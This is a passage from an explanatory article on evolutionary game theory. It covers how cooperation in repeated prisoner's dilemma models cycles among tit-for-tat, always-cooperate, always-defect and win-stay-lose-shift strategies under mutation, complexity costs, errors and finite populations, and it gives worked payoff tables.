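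Removing hubs altogether also harms cooperation. *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack* (2009) finds that cooperation survives the random removal of many players but, if conditions favour defection, declines quickly when the best-connected players are removed. The decline is closely related to the network breaking into separate pieces.

Much of this depends on players adding up their payoffs rather than averaging them. When Tomassini and colleagues used average payoffs, switching hubs to defection had no noticeable effect, but cooperation was already much lower. With average payoffs and b = 1.5, a defecting hub can outscore every possible cooperator only if more than two-thirds of its neighbours cooperate. A hub with 100 neighbours is unlikely to reach that share by chance when cooperation is low, whereas the influential node in Kim and colleagues' model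 depended on only eight neighbours.

Adding up payoffs also makes the results depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to every payoff gives a player with 100 links an extra 100 but a player with four links only 4. Each pair still faces the same dilemma, yet hubs become more attractive to imitate, whether they cooperate or defect. Tomassini and colleagues found that subtracting 1 from every payoff could reduce cooperation, while adding 5 produced high cooperation in some runs and mass defection in others.

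The order of updating affects the size of the cascades. In the same study, updating players in random order under the copy-the-best rule raised cooperation and greatly reduced its fluctuations, just as it weakened the breakdowns caused by a single influential node. Eguíluz and colleagues say their main results also hold without simultaneous updating, but they present no examples of cascades under that condition. The check Zimmermann and colleagues describe covers only the average level of cooperation.

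## How does tit-for-tat give way to defection?

Tit-for-tat (TFT) gives way to defection indirectly. Players who always cooperate (ALLC) spread among TFT players, and players who always defect (ALLD) then exploit them. TFT can later replace ALLD. Cooperation can therefore collapse and recover even in a well-mixed population with no hubs or influential players, as long as the same two players meet repeatedly.

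TFT cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's last move. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* treats ALLC, ALLD and TFT as the traditional starting point for models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Which strategy can invade which

The table shows what the player in each row earns over ten rounds when T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.1. The complexity cost κ is the amount deducted from a TFT player's earnings in each ten-round game for keeping track of its partner.

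| Player | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| ALLD | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| TFT | 30 − κ | 9.1 − κ | 30 − κ |

ALLD earns 14 against TFT, with 5 from the first round and 1 from each of the other nine. In a large population, a rare newcomer nearly always meets the majority type, and each step of the cycle depends on this.

1. **ALLD to TFT.** A lone TFT player earns at most 9.1 while the defectors earn 10, so it starts at a small disadvantage. But two TFT players earn 30 from each other. If κ is zero, TFT does better than ALLD once it exceeds 5.3 per cent of the population.
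2. **TFT to ALLC.** Everyone cooperates, so an ALLC player earns 30 and a TFT player earns 30 − κ. Any complexity cost favours ALLC. Without one, the two strategies are neutral and ALLC can spread only by drift.
3. **ALLC to ALLD.** A lone defector earns 50 while the cooperators around it earn 30.

ALLD cannot take over directly from TFT, because a lone defector among TFT players earns 14 while they earn about 30. ALLC has to spread first, but it doesn't have to take over completely. When κ is zero, a rare defector does better than everyone else once ALLC players make up more than 44 per cent of the population.

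ALLD is the only strict equilibrium here, meaning the only strategy for which a player earns less by switching when everyone else keeps playing it. Small groups of TFT or ALLC players would therefore not spread in an infinite population of defectors.

### Why a finite population spends so much time on TFT

*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) found that a finite population with mutation cycles from always defect (ALLD) to tit-for-tat (TFT) to always cooperate (ALLC) and back to ALLD. Averaged over time, the population can be concentrated entirely on TFT, even though TFT isn't a strict equilibrium.

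The shift from tit-for-tat to defection is easiest to explain when mutation is so rare that each mutant's strategy takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears. Nearly all the time, then, everyone plays the same strategy, and the population jumps between three such uniform states. The chance of each jump depends on which mutant appears and how likely it is to take over.

The chances below are for a Moran process with 100 players, using the payoffs above as fitness and no complexity cost.

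| Everyone plays | Mutant | Chance that the mutant takes over |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | TFT | 4.6% |
| ALLD | ALLC | Practically 0 |
| TFT | ALLC | 1% |
| TFT | ALLD | Practically 0 |
| ALLC | ALLD | 41% |
| ALLC | TFT | 1% |

The probability that a single TFT mutant takes over a population of defectors is well above the neutral 1 per cent, so selection favours TFT replacing ALLD, even though the first TFT player earns less than the defectors. Random drift only has to raise the number of TFT players from one to seven for them to earn more than the defectors.

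If both possible mutants are equally common, a population of defectors lasts for about 44 mutations on average. A TFT population lasts for 200, because half the mutants are defectors, who almost always fail, and the other half are ALLC players, who take over only one time in a hundred. An ALLC population lasts for about five. Over a long run, the population is all TFT 81 per cent of the time, all ALLD 17 per cent and all ALLC 2 per cent.

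A single deviant from a strict equilibrium earns less, but the population may not stay there for long. In this example, it is easier for the population to leave ALLD, where another strategy must spread despite a small payoff disadvantage, than to leave TFT by drift.

The result is sensitive to the complexity cost, κ. If κ is 0.8, which is less than 3 per cent of what two TFT players earn together, ALLC's chance of replacing TFT rises to 2.9 per cent and TFT's chance of replacing ALLD falls to 1.9 per cent. The population then spends 58 per cent of its time on ALLD and 39 per cent on TFT. It still goes through the same cycle, but it now defects most of the time instead of cooperating.

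Bladon and colleagues describe the oscillations reported in 2005 as stochastic quasi-cycles, but when mutation is this rare, they are more like switching among three uniform states instead of two.

### More players, more rounds or rarer mutation

TFT needs a fixed share of the population to do better than ALLD, so the required number of TFT players grows with the population. Seven are enough in a population of 100, but a population of 10,000 requires about 530, and that many are very unlikely to arise by chance while selection favors ALLD. More rounds lower the required share because the loss in the first round matters less. With 1,000 rounds, six TFT players in a population of 10,000 are enough.

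The next table repeats the calculation for different population sizes and numbers of rounds, again with rare mutation and no complexity cost.

| Players | Rounds | Chance that a TFT mutant replaces ALLD | Time on TFT | Time on ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.6% | 81% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.13% | 57% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 10 | About 1 in 10 trillion | Almost none | Almost all |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 99% | 1% |

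In *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) proved that the general pattern holds for a broad class of imitation rules. Their model has no complexity cost and adds a fourth strategy, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). WSLS starts by cooperating, repeats its last move after earning R or T, and switches after earning P or S.

They showed that, for any fixed number of rounds, a large enough population spends almost all its time on ALLD. With infinitely many rounds, TFT's first-round loss to ALLD no longer affects its average payoff, and a large population spends almost no time on ALLD. If 2R > T + P, it spends two-thirds of its time on TFT and one-third on WSLS. Otherwise, it spends almost all its time on TFT. That is the case with the payoffs used here, since 2R and T + P are both 6.

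The two-to-one ratio arises because populations move from WSLS to TFT twice as often as they move the other way. A WSLS population can drift directly to TFT or to ALLC. If it drifts to ALLC, ALLD soon replaces ALLC, and TFT then replaces ALLD. A TFT population can drift to WSLS or ALLC, but the route through ALLC leads back to TFT, so only direct drift leads to WSLS.

So the result is defection if the population grows first and conditional cooperation if the number of rounds does. Real populations and games are both finite, so a third result of Fudenberg and Imhof is more useful. They proved that, for any range of population sizes above a certain minimum, enough rounds bring the time shares as close as desired to those of the infinite game. This confirmed a conjecture from the 2005 paper. The last row of the table shows the effect.

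In all these results, the mutation rate goes to zero before the population grows. Fudenberg and Imhof warn that if the limits are taken in the opposite order, the population may not stay near the uniform states. The neutral step from TFT to ALLC requires mutations to be especially rare, because a successful neutral takeover among 10,000 players lasts about 100 million steps. If mutants appear more often than once in that time, defectors can arrive while ALLC is still spreading. In an infinite population, constant mutation can turn the irregular jumps into a regular cycle.

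### What happens when players make mistakes

Mistakes weaken TFT much more than a small complexity cost does. When one of two TFT players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern. Over infinitely many rounds with rare mistakes, their average payoff falls to (R + S + T + P)/4, which with the payoffs used here is about 2.3 per round instead of 3. ALLC players avoid this because they don't retaliate, so they can invade TFT quickly without relying on drift.

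In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) calculated the effect for 100 players and infinitely many rounds. They added a fourth strategy to the usual three, one that does the opposite of the partner's last move. In their example, a TFT mutant replaced ALLD with probability 1.3 per cent, slightly above the 1 per cent expected without selection, and the whole population played ALLD 61.9 per cent of the time. ALLD remained the most common strategy under both weak and strong selection.

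In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) reached a stronger conclusion for large populations with rare mutation. The population spent almost all its time playing TFT when only TFT and ALLD competed, but almost all its time playing ALLD once ALLC was added. Two years earlier, they had found that the cycle could favour TFT; they now found that mistakes could reverse that result, even with infinitely many rounds.

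### Can win-stay, lose-shift end the cycle?

WSLS fixes both of TFT's weaknesses. If one of two WSLS players defects by mistake, it earns T and defects again, while its partner earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P, so both return to cooperation. ALLC players cannot drift into a WSLS population, because a WSLS player who accidentally defects against one earns T and keeps defecting.

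WSLS is vulnerable to ALLD. After each round of mutual defection, a WSLS player tries cooperating again, so a defector exploits it every second round. In the donation game, the defector averages b/2 per round, while two WSLS players matched with each other earn about b − c each. WSLS can resist a few defectors only if b − c is larger than b/2, which requires b/c > 2.

Resisting defectors is easier than replacing them. Imhof and colleagues found that when only the two compete, WSLS prevails against ALLD if b/c exceeds 3 under weak selection, or about 3.6 under strong selection. If TFT is also present, the threshold falls to 2 at any intensity of selection, because TFT replaces ALLD and WSLS then replaces TFT.

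The change around this threshold is sharp. With 10,000 players and all four strategies, the population spends 92 per cent of the time in ALLD when b/c is 2, and 96.5 per cent in WSLS when b/c is 2.5. When b/c is 3, the WSLS share rounds to 100 per cent. TFT makes the change possible, although its share never exceeds 2 per cent in these calculations.

WSLS can therefore almost stop the cycle among these four strategies, but its lead shrinks when more strategies are available. Baek and colleagues also considered all 16 deterministic strategies that respond only to both players' moves in the previous round. When the cost of cooperation was low, WSLS was still the most common strategy, but it accounted for only 26.0 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent for ALLD. When the cost was higher, ALLD led with 26.6 per cent and WSLS fell to 7.8 per cent.

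### Can any strategy last forever?

García and van Veelen (2018) argue in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that no strategy can last if players can invent any other. This applies to games where each round is followed by another with a fixed, sufficiently high probability. They say that for every equilibrium, some neutral mutant can spread by drift and allow a third strategy to invade that could not have done so without it. They call this an indirect invasion. The path from TFT through ALLC to ALLD is one example.

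Drift can end defection in the same way. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner, so in a population of defectors it always defects and earns the same as ALLD. Once suspicious tit-for-tat has drifted to a large enough share of the population, a player who cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner can do better than both strategies. Against suspicious tit-for-tat, this player loses the first round but gets mutual cooperation from the second round on.

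In the simulations by García and van Veelen, T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and games last four rounds on average. The newcomer then averages 9 points per game against suspicious tit-for-tat and 2.25 against ALLD, while the residents average 4. The newcomer can invade once suspicious tit-for-tat exceeds about 26 per cent of the population.

One study represented strategies as small machines that mutation could enlarge without a fixed limit, and cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly in populations of 512 and 1,024. It also cites earlier work in which indirect invasions caused more than 80 per cent of the moves out of equilibria in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

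This doesn't contradict the success of WSLS among four strategies, because such a small set may lack the mutants needed to undermine it. Knowing that there is a path out of every equilibrium also isn't enough to predict how long the population takes to find it. García and van Veelen accept that the average level of cooperation can depend on how mutation produces new strategies, even if the cycles remain.

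Mistakes are a more serious challenge to the claim that no strategy can win. A neutral mutant differs from the residents only in situations that never arise between them, such as how an ALLC player would respond to a defection in a population where nobody defects. If players sometimes make mistakes, those situations arise and the difference affects payoffs. Imhof and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin that WSLS is evolutionarily stable, in a sense adapted to games with errors, among all strategies of finite complexity. But García and van Veelen point to simulations by Kristian Lindgren in which cycles appeared even with occasional mistakes. Lindgren's runs lasted up to 90,000 generations. Later simulations by David Fogel, most of which stopped after 200 generations, were too short to show whether the cooperation that had evolved would collapse again.

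## When does mutation produce a regular cycle?

Mutation can produce a regular cycle when ALLD, TFT and ALLC displace one another in turn and TFT carries a small complexity cost. In an infinite population without mutation, the swings between the three strategies widen until defectors win. Toupo and colleagues showed that a little mutation can hold the swings at a fixed size, producing a limit cycle instead of the irregular jumps that occur in small populations.

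### Why defectors win without mutation

Toupo and colleagues used Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) in a well-mixed population where each pair plays infinitely many rounds. Payoffs are averages per round, so TFT's first-round loss disappears, and κ is now a deduction per round. With x, y and z as the shares of ALLD, TFT and ALLC, the payoffs are

f_x = x + y + 5z

f_y = x + 3y + 3z − κ

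f_z = 3y + 3z.

If κ is zero, the mixtures of TFT and ALLC form a line of neutral steady states. Rare defectors can't spread while TFT makes up more than half the population, because a defector then earns 5 − 4y, which is less than the cooperators' 3. Almost every starting population ends up on this line.

For any positive κ, the mixtures on the line are no longer steady, because ALLC gains on TFT until defectors can return. For κ below 2/3 there is still one steady mixture of all three strategies, with x = κ, y = (2 − κ)/4 and z = (2 − 3κ)/4. At κ = 0.04 it contains 4 per cent ALLD, 49 per cent TFT and 47 per cent ALLC. This mixture is unstable, and a population that starts close to it circles around it, with each turn about 40 per cent wider than the last. Eventually ALLD takes over, and TFT can't come back because a rare TFT player among defectors earns κ less than they do.

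These widening swings cannot settle into a limit cycle, because a theorem rules out limit cycles in replicator equations with three strategies. Some of those equations have paths that repeat exactly, but these paths form a continuous nested family. A small disturbance moves the population to a neighbouring path, and it does not return to the original one.

### What changes when TFT mutates into ALLC

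The replicator-mutator equation adds mutation by tracking where each strategy's new players come from:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j f_j Q_ji − x_i φ.

Here x_i is the share of strategy i, φ is the average payoff in the population, and Q_ji is the probability that a newcomer who copies strategy j ends up playing i. The sum covers both faithful copies and mutants. Without mutation, the equation reduces to the replicator equation. Because f_j multiplies Q_ji, a more successful strategy also produces more mutants.

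Imhof and colleagues had already found a limit cycle in this equation in 2005, with every strategy mutating into both others at the same rate. Toupo and colleagues asked which values of μ and κ produce it, and whether all those mutations are necessary. To find out, they allowed only one at a time. If TFT can mutate into ALLC and nothing else mutates, the equations are

dx/dt = x(f_x − φ)

dy/dt = y(f_y − φ) − μy f_y,

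and ALLC gains what TFT loses through mutation. There are four possible outcomes, depending on μ and κ. The table shows them for μ = 0.01.

| Complexity cost κ | Steady mixtures of all three strategies | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.540 | None | ALLD takes over |
| Below 0.540, but too high for a cycle | Two, both unstable | ALLD takes over from almost any start |
| Lower still, down to about 0.0018 | Two, both unstable | Limit cycle or ALLD, depending on the start |
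| Below about 0.0018 | One stable, one unstable | Steady cooperation or ALLD, depending on the start |

Each boundary is a bifurcation, a critical value at which the kind of long-run behaviour, or the set of steady states, changes. The boundary at 0.540 is a saddle-node bifurcation, where two steady states appear together as κ falls. One of them is a saddle, which attracts the population from some directions and repels it in others. Toupo and colleagues give the position of this boundary as

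κ = [μ(μ − 11) − 4√6 √(μ(3μ + 1)) + 6]/(μ + 3)².

With μ = 0.01, the numerator is 4.896 and the denominator is 9.060, so κ is 0.540. If TFT costs more than this, no steady mixture of the three strategies exists.

The limit cycle appears at a lower κ, through a homoclinic bifurcation. At this boundary, a path leaves the saddle, goes around the other steady state and returns to the saddle. At a slightly lower κ, the loop no longer touches the saddle and becomes a limit cycle that attracts nearby paths. At a slightly higher κ, the loop doesn't close, and the population escapes to ALLD. Just below the boundary, cycles are very slow because the population lingers near the saddle on each turn. Toupo and colleagues had no formula for this boundary and located it numerically.

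As κ falls further, the cycle shrinks until it disappears into the steady state at its centre, which becomes stable. This is a Hopf bifurcation. At μ = 0.01 it happens at a κ of about 0.0018, less than a thousandth of the 3 points that cooperators earn per round. At μ = 0.05, the Hopf boundary is at about 0.053 and the saddle-node boundary at 0.334.

Mutation probably limits the swings partly because it has the most effect on a rare strategy. A few mutants from TFT multiply ALLC's numbers when ALLC has almost died out, but hardly matter when it is common. This keeps the population away from the extreme mixtures it would otherwise reach. The same mutation also reduces TFT, as the complexity cost does, so its overall effect is hard to predict without solving the equations.

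### A cycle with only brief spikes of defection

If ALLD mutates into ALLC instead, the same four outcomes are possible. Toupo and colleagues plotted one cycle over time for μ = 0.08 and κ = 0.04. TFT and ALLC made up nearly the whole population except during brief spikes of defectors. This regular cycle therefore looks much like a series of breakdowns and recoveries, and an observer would need to see several of them to notice the fixed period.

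In the equations, the unstable steady state inside this cycle is at about 8 per cent ALLD, 41 per cent TFT and 51 per cent ALLC. A small disturbance circles this state about once every 36 time units and grows by nearly a quarter on each turn. The growth stops when the population reaches the limit cycle.

With the same μ and κ, there is also a stable state with no TFT, about 90 per cent ALLD and 10 per cent ALLC. The boundary between the starting points that lead to the cycle and those that lead to this state passes through a saddle at about 79 per cent ALLD, 9 per cent TFT and 13 per cent ALLC. A population without TFT always ends up mostly defecting, because no other strategy mutates into TFT here.

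Toupo and colleagues write that the slightest mutation lets the population avoid a collapse into total defection. When the cycle exists alongside a state near ALLD, however, this is true only for some starting points, and the population can still collapse from others.

### Does the pattern of mutation matter?

Toupo and colleagues found limit cycles for all six one-way mutations, and every cycle ran from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. In each case, cycles existed for arbitrarily small μ and κ, provided the two were in suitable proportion. Even mutation from TFT to ALLD, which adds defectors, can therefore cause cooperation to return repeatedly.

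The result for arbitrarily small κ depends on the game having infinitely many rounds, because in a finite game TFT still loses to ALLD in the first round, however small κ is.

Uniform mutation, where each strategy mutates into each of the others with probability μ, also produces cycles for arbitrarily small μ and κ. Unlike in the two one-way cases above, the state near ALLD disappears for some parameter values, and the cycle then attracts the population from almost any starting state.

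Xu and Wang (2018) provide numbers for this version in *Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory*, using the same payoffs and fixing μ at 0.006.

| Complexity cost κ | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Steady mixture, mostly TFT and ALLC |
| 0.2 | Limit cycle only |
| 0.22 to 0.25 | Limit cycle or a state near ALLD, depending on the start |
| 0.35 | State near ALLD only |

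Raising κ from 0.2 to 0.22 is therefore enough to make the outcome depend on the starting point. Xu and Wang also added random fluctuations, which can carry the population between the cycle and the state near ALLD. As κ rose through this range, the population became more likely to be near ALLD. Raising the reward R had the opposite effect, first removing the state near ALLD and then turning the cycle into steady cooperation.

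They call the cooperative state "Peace" and the defecting one "War", and explain the cycle by population growth and competition for scarce resources. The model includes neither of these, and its cycle comes only from payoffs and mutation.

Raising the mutation rate can produce the cycle and then end it. With κ fixed at 0.22, Xu and Wang found only the state near ALLD at the lowest mutation rates. As the rate increased, they found both that state and the cycle, then only the cycle. At still higher rates, the population settled at a steady mixture with more than 20 per cent ALLD. In a different game, where some players exclude defectors from the group, *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) also reports that oscillations disappear above a critical mutation rate.

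Toupo and colleagues conjectured that every pattern of mutation among ALLD, TFT and ALLC allows limit cycles at arbitrarily small μ and κ. They had checked only a few patterns and warned that the conjecture "could well be false". It still seems to be open.

The closest result concerns rock-paper-scissors, which has the same circular structure. Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, turned to it because they could not prove the original conjecture. In their version the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1 + ε. For patterns of mutation that leave an equal three-way split as a steady state, they proved that stable cycles appear as μ falls below

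μ = ε/(3m),

where m is the number of one-way mutations allowed. With ε = 0.18 and all six mutations, the critical rate is 0.01. An earlier paper, *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009), had found the cycle for this uniform case. Toupo and Strogatz also found cycles when only one strategy mutates into one other, but they had no proof for every pattern.

This supports the conjecture only indirectly. Players in the rock-paper-scissors model mutate at a fixed rate, while the number of mutants in the prisoner's dilemma model depends on payoffs. Toupo and Strogatz did not check whether their result holds when mutation depends on payoffs. *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices* (2024) describes proofs of Hopf bifurcations for a class of games with circulant payoff tables, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Rock-paper-scissors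 has such a table, but the game between ALLD, TFT and ALLC does not. According to the same survey, the replicator equation without mutation can produce limit cycles and chaos when there are four or more strategies.

Mutation can also stabilise an equilibrium instead of producing a cycle. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019) finds this effect in games between separate populations, each with its own strategies. At very low mutation rates, the oscillations can die away so slowly that they look permanent over a short period.

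### Cycles when players know the last round

Regular cycles can also occur when all players know how many rounds they will play. Standard theory predicts that these players will defect from the start. Defecting is always better in the last round, so nobody can expect cooperation then. This makes defecting better in the second-to-last round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

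Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, tested whether this argument holds under evolution. They used an infinite population, fixed R = 1 and S = 0, and varied T and P. Players switched at a constant rate μ to a strategy drawn at random from the whole set, including their own.

Their simple set contains the strategies S0, S1, S2 and so on. A player using Sk cooperates in the first k rounds as long as the partner has not defected, and otherwise defects. In a ten-round game, S9 does better than S10 against S10 because it defects only in the last round. S8 then does better than S9, and so on until S0, which always defects, dominates.

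With P = 0.2 and T = 1.33, cooperation returned in regular cycles at a mutation rate of about 0.004, but not at 0.00024. In a population of S0 players, any more cooperative strategy loses 0.2 by cooperating in the first round. Ignoring the games these ten strategies play with one another, selection therefore limits their combined share of the population to about 1.7 per cent at the higher mutation rate and 0.1 per cent at the lower one. At the lower rate, they meet one another too rarely to benefit. Lindgren and Verendel proved that for any values of T and P, the state dominated by S0 is stable if mutation is rare enough.

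They then added two types of strategy.

- Followers defect in the first round but cooperate in the second if the partner cooperated in the first.
- Convincers cooperate in the first two rounds, whatever the partner does.

After that, both types keep cooperating until a chosen round unless the partner defects.

Among defectors, a Follower earns as much as S0, so selection doesn't remove it and mutation can slowly make Followers more common. Convincers can then invade. If Followers are prepared to cooperate until the last round and a Convincer defects only in the tenth, the Convincer earns 9.33 against a Follower and 1.6 against S0, while S0 players and Followers all earn 2. The Convincer therefore does better once Followers exceed about 5 per cent of the population. Cooperation then spreads, until players who defect earlier and earlier undermine it again.

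With this larger set, cooperation returned at both mutation rates. For low values of T and P, Lindgren and Verendel found no stable steady state even at a mutation rate of about one in a trillion. In longer games, cooperation recurred over a wider range of payoffs. For some payoffs, a cycle existed alongside a stable state of defection, as in the game with TFT.

The result for the simple set is proved, but the evidence for the larger set is numerical. The test for recurrence was also lenient, since the average payoff only had to return repeatedly to 5 per cent above that of full defection, although many cycles went far higher. Cycles can persist when mutation is very rare, but the share of each cycle with substantial cooperation shrank towards zero as mutation became rarer, because Followers took longer to accumulate.

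More frequent mutation can favour cooperation in other versions of the game too. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model by McNamara and colleagues in which the game ends as soon as someone defects. Players defected early when mutation was rare but cooperated for longer when it was common.

### Cycles in groups

In a larger group, a player can't retaliate against one defector without also hurting the cooperators. Eriksson and Lindgren, in *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied groups in which each player chooses one move to use against everyone else and earns the average payoff from these two-player games. Each player cooperates only if at least a threshold number of the others do. In a group of six, the threshold ranges from 0, which means always cooperating, to 6, which means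 always defecting because there are only five others.

Players with a requirement of 5 play a role similar to TFT. They cooperate if everyone else does, but stop if even one player defects. This game also has infinitely many rounds.

With T = 1.6, P = 0.33 and μ = 0.0001, Eriksson and Lindgren found what appeared to be a stable limit cycle.

1. Everyone cooperates, so all strategies except unconditional defection earn the same. Mutation slowly moves the population towards an even mixture of them, which includes many players who tolerate defectors.
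2. Unconditional defectors spread quickly. For a time, the population consists mainly of them and players who require only two other cooperators.
3. Players with a requirement of 5 grow at the defectors' expense, until the defectors suddenly almost disappear and cooperation returns.

This cycle needs no complexity cost, because mutation alone wears down the protection against defectors. Mutation also sets the period, because most of the cycle is slow drift among cooperating strategies, at a speed proportional to the mutation rate μ. Halving μ therefore roughly doubles the period.

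Earlier analyses assumed that the population settles after each mutation before the next one occurs, and concluded that cooperation is difficult in larger groups. Eriksson and Lindgren showed that for some payoffs the population returns to equilibrium so slowly that this assumption fails even when mutation is rare. In groups of six, this happens when P is just below 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Selection is then so weak that a small flow of mutants can replace the expected equilibrium with a cycle or a more cooperative steady state. Larger groups have more of these critical values of P.

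In groups of four, the outcome also depended on the starting population. Populations that began with only unconditional defectors settled at low cooperation for a wide range of payoffs. For many of the same payoffs, cooperation persisted in populations that began with only players who required all three others to cooperate.

A regular cycle of this kind may also require a very large population. *The effect of finite population size on the evolutionary dynamics*, a follow-up by Eriksson and Lindgren, added chance to the choice of who reproduces. The cycle stayed regular with 100 million players, but its period fluctuated when there were only a million. With 10,000 players, the population alternated between irregular cycles and steadier mixtures of three or more strategies. Eriksson and Lindgren suggest that stable mixtures may exist alongside the cycle, with random fluctuations moving the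 population between the two.

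## Can chance alone keep cooperation oscillating?

Chance can keep cooperation oscillating in a quasi-cycle if an infinite population would spiral back to a steady mixture after a disturbance. Chance only causes the disturbances, while the payoffs and mutation create the tendency to oscillate.

Bladon and colleagues analysed ALLC, ALLD and TFT mathematically to explain oscillations that Imhof and colleagues had seen in simulations. They used the same ten-round game as the earlier tables on tit-for-tat, with κ again deducted once per game.

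### Why the swings don't die out

With κ = 0.8 and μ = 0.01, an infinite population settles at about 32 per cent ALLC, 14 per cent ALLD and 54 per cent TFT. Let u and v be the deviations of ALLC and ALLD from these shares, multiplied by √N. For a Moran process close to the steady mixture, the method of Bladon and colleagues gives

du/dt = −0.044u − 0.039v + noise

dv/dt = 0.084u + 0.011v + noise.

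A chance surplus of ALLC makes ALLD grow, because defectors have more players to exploit. The extra defectors push ALLC below its usual share, and then ALLD declines too. Without noise, one full cycle takes about 63 generations of N replacements each and leaves only 13 per cent of the original deviation.

The eigenvalues of these equations, −0.016 ± 0.050i, contain the same information. They have the form −γ ± iω, where γ is the damping, the rate at which deviations shrink, and ω is the speed of rotation. If the eigenvalues were real, deviations would shrink without circling, and noise would produce fluctuations with no rhythm.

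The noise itself has no rhythm, since it contains pushes of every frequency in equal strength. Pushes that happen to keep time with the rotation build on one another, while the rest largely cancel out. A power spectrum shows this by measuring how much of the fluctuation occurs at each frequency s. McKane and Newman, in *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity*, derived a formula for it in a model of predators and prey. In the notation used here, it is

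P(s) = (α + βs²)/[(s² − Ω²)² + 4γ²s²], where Ω² = ω² + γ²,

and α and β depend on the noise. If damping is weak, the spectrum has a peak near s = Ω, where the denominator is about 4γ²Ω². Halving γ makes the peak about four times as high and half as wide, which doubles the total variance. The typical swing in a strategy's share is therefore roughly proportional to

1/√(γN).

Averaging hides these cycles too. Single runs of the predator-prey model kept oscillating, but the average of 500 runs settled at a constant level, as the infinite-population equations predict.

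### Where quasi-cycles appear

Here μ is again the rate of mutation to each particular alternative strategy. At κ = 0.8, the steady mixture of all three strategies is stable only if μ is above about 0.0016. Just below that rate, the population can follow a limit cycle. A second stable state, near ALLD, disappears when μ reaches about 0.005.

The table applies the linear equation to the Moran process at three mutation rates, with κ = 0.8. The last column gives the standard deviation of ALLD's share in a population of 100,000.

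| μ | Steady share of ALLC, ALLD, TFT | Generations per turn | Deviation left after one turn without noise | Typical deviation in ALLD's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 36%, 10%, 53% | 70 | 87% | 3.6 points |
| 0.01 | 32%, 14%, 54% | 63 | 13% | 1.0 point |
| 0.05 | 24%, 35%, 41% | 54 | 0.1% | 0.7 points |

The swings are largest and most regular just above the mutation rate μ at which a stable mixture replaces the limit cycle. At μ = 0.05 the eigenvalues are still complex, but a deviation almost vanishes before it completes one cycle, so any rhythm would be hard to see. Bladon and colleagues found that, at low complexity costs, as μ falls the steady state changes from one where deviations oscillate as they shrink to one where they shrink without oscillating, and then back again.

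The predicted spectra for all three strategies agreed almost perfectly with those from about 10,000 simulated runs with 12,000 players, κ = 0.8 and μ = 0.01. They had a clear peak at the expected frequency. About 240 mutants appear per generation in these runs, so no strategy is absent for long. Under the rare mutation discussed earlier, the population instead jumps between uniform states.

Bladon and colleagues add that, for some parameters, the swings in populations of up to about 10,000 can be as large as the strategies' usual shares. That is plausible only near the limit cycle. With 10,000 players, the linear equation gives a typical deviation in ALLD's share of about 3 percentage points at μ = 0.01 but 11 at μ = 0.002. ALLD's usual share at μ = 0.002 is only 10 per cent, so a typical downward deviation would take it below zero, and the linear equation is no longer reliable.

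### How much does the imitation rule matter?

Bladon and colleagues compared the Moran process with three other rules.

- In the linear Moran process, a player's chance of reproducing depends on the difference between its payoff and the population average.
- In the local process, two players compare payoffs, and the chance that one replaces the other rises in a straight line with the gap.
- In the Fermi process, they also compare payoffs, but the chance follows an S-shaped curve.

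All four processes produced quasi-cycles. At κ = 0.8 and μ = 0.05, the Fermi process had the fastest and largest quasi-cycles, while the spectra of the two Moran processes looked identical. The Fermi process needs the highest mutation rate to make the steady mixture stable, followed by the local, linear Moran and Moran processes. At the same μ, the Fermi process is therefore closest to a limit cycle and has the weakest damping.

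The rules in this comparison differ in both shape and strength of selection. Under the Fermi rule, a player who earned two points more over ten rounds replaces the other with probability 88 per cent. Under the Moran rule, a player with 27 points is only 8 per cent more likely to reproduce than one with 25. The larger swings may therefore reflect stronger selection, and a fairer test would match how strongly the rules respond to a typical payoff gap.

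### Quasi-cycles with win-stay, lose-shift

Bladon and colleagues then added WSLS to a version in which pairs play infinitely many rounds with occasional mistakes and TFT has no complexity cost. They again found a steady mixture that is stable at some mutation and error rates, with quasi-cycles around it. At μ = 0.02 and an error rate of 0.01, WSLS and ALLD both fluctuated strongly, by similar amounts. For some settings, WSLS could temporarily be the most common strategy even though ALLD was the most common in the steady mixture.

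WSLS can nearly stop the cycle when mutation is extremely rare, but not when it is frequent. With four strategies and μ = 0.02, 6 per cent of newcomers mutate, which keeps every strategy present, so the strategies can keep displacing one another.

### When the noise comes from small samples

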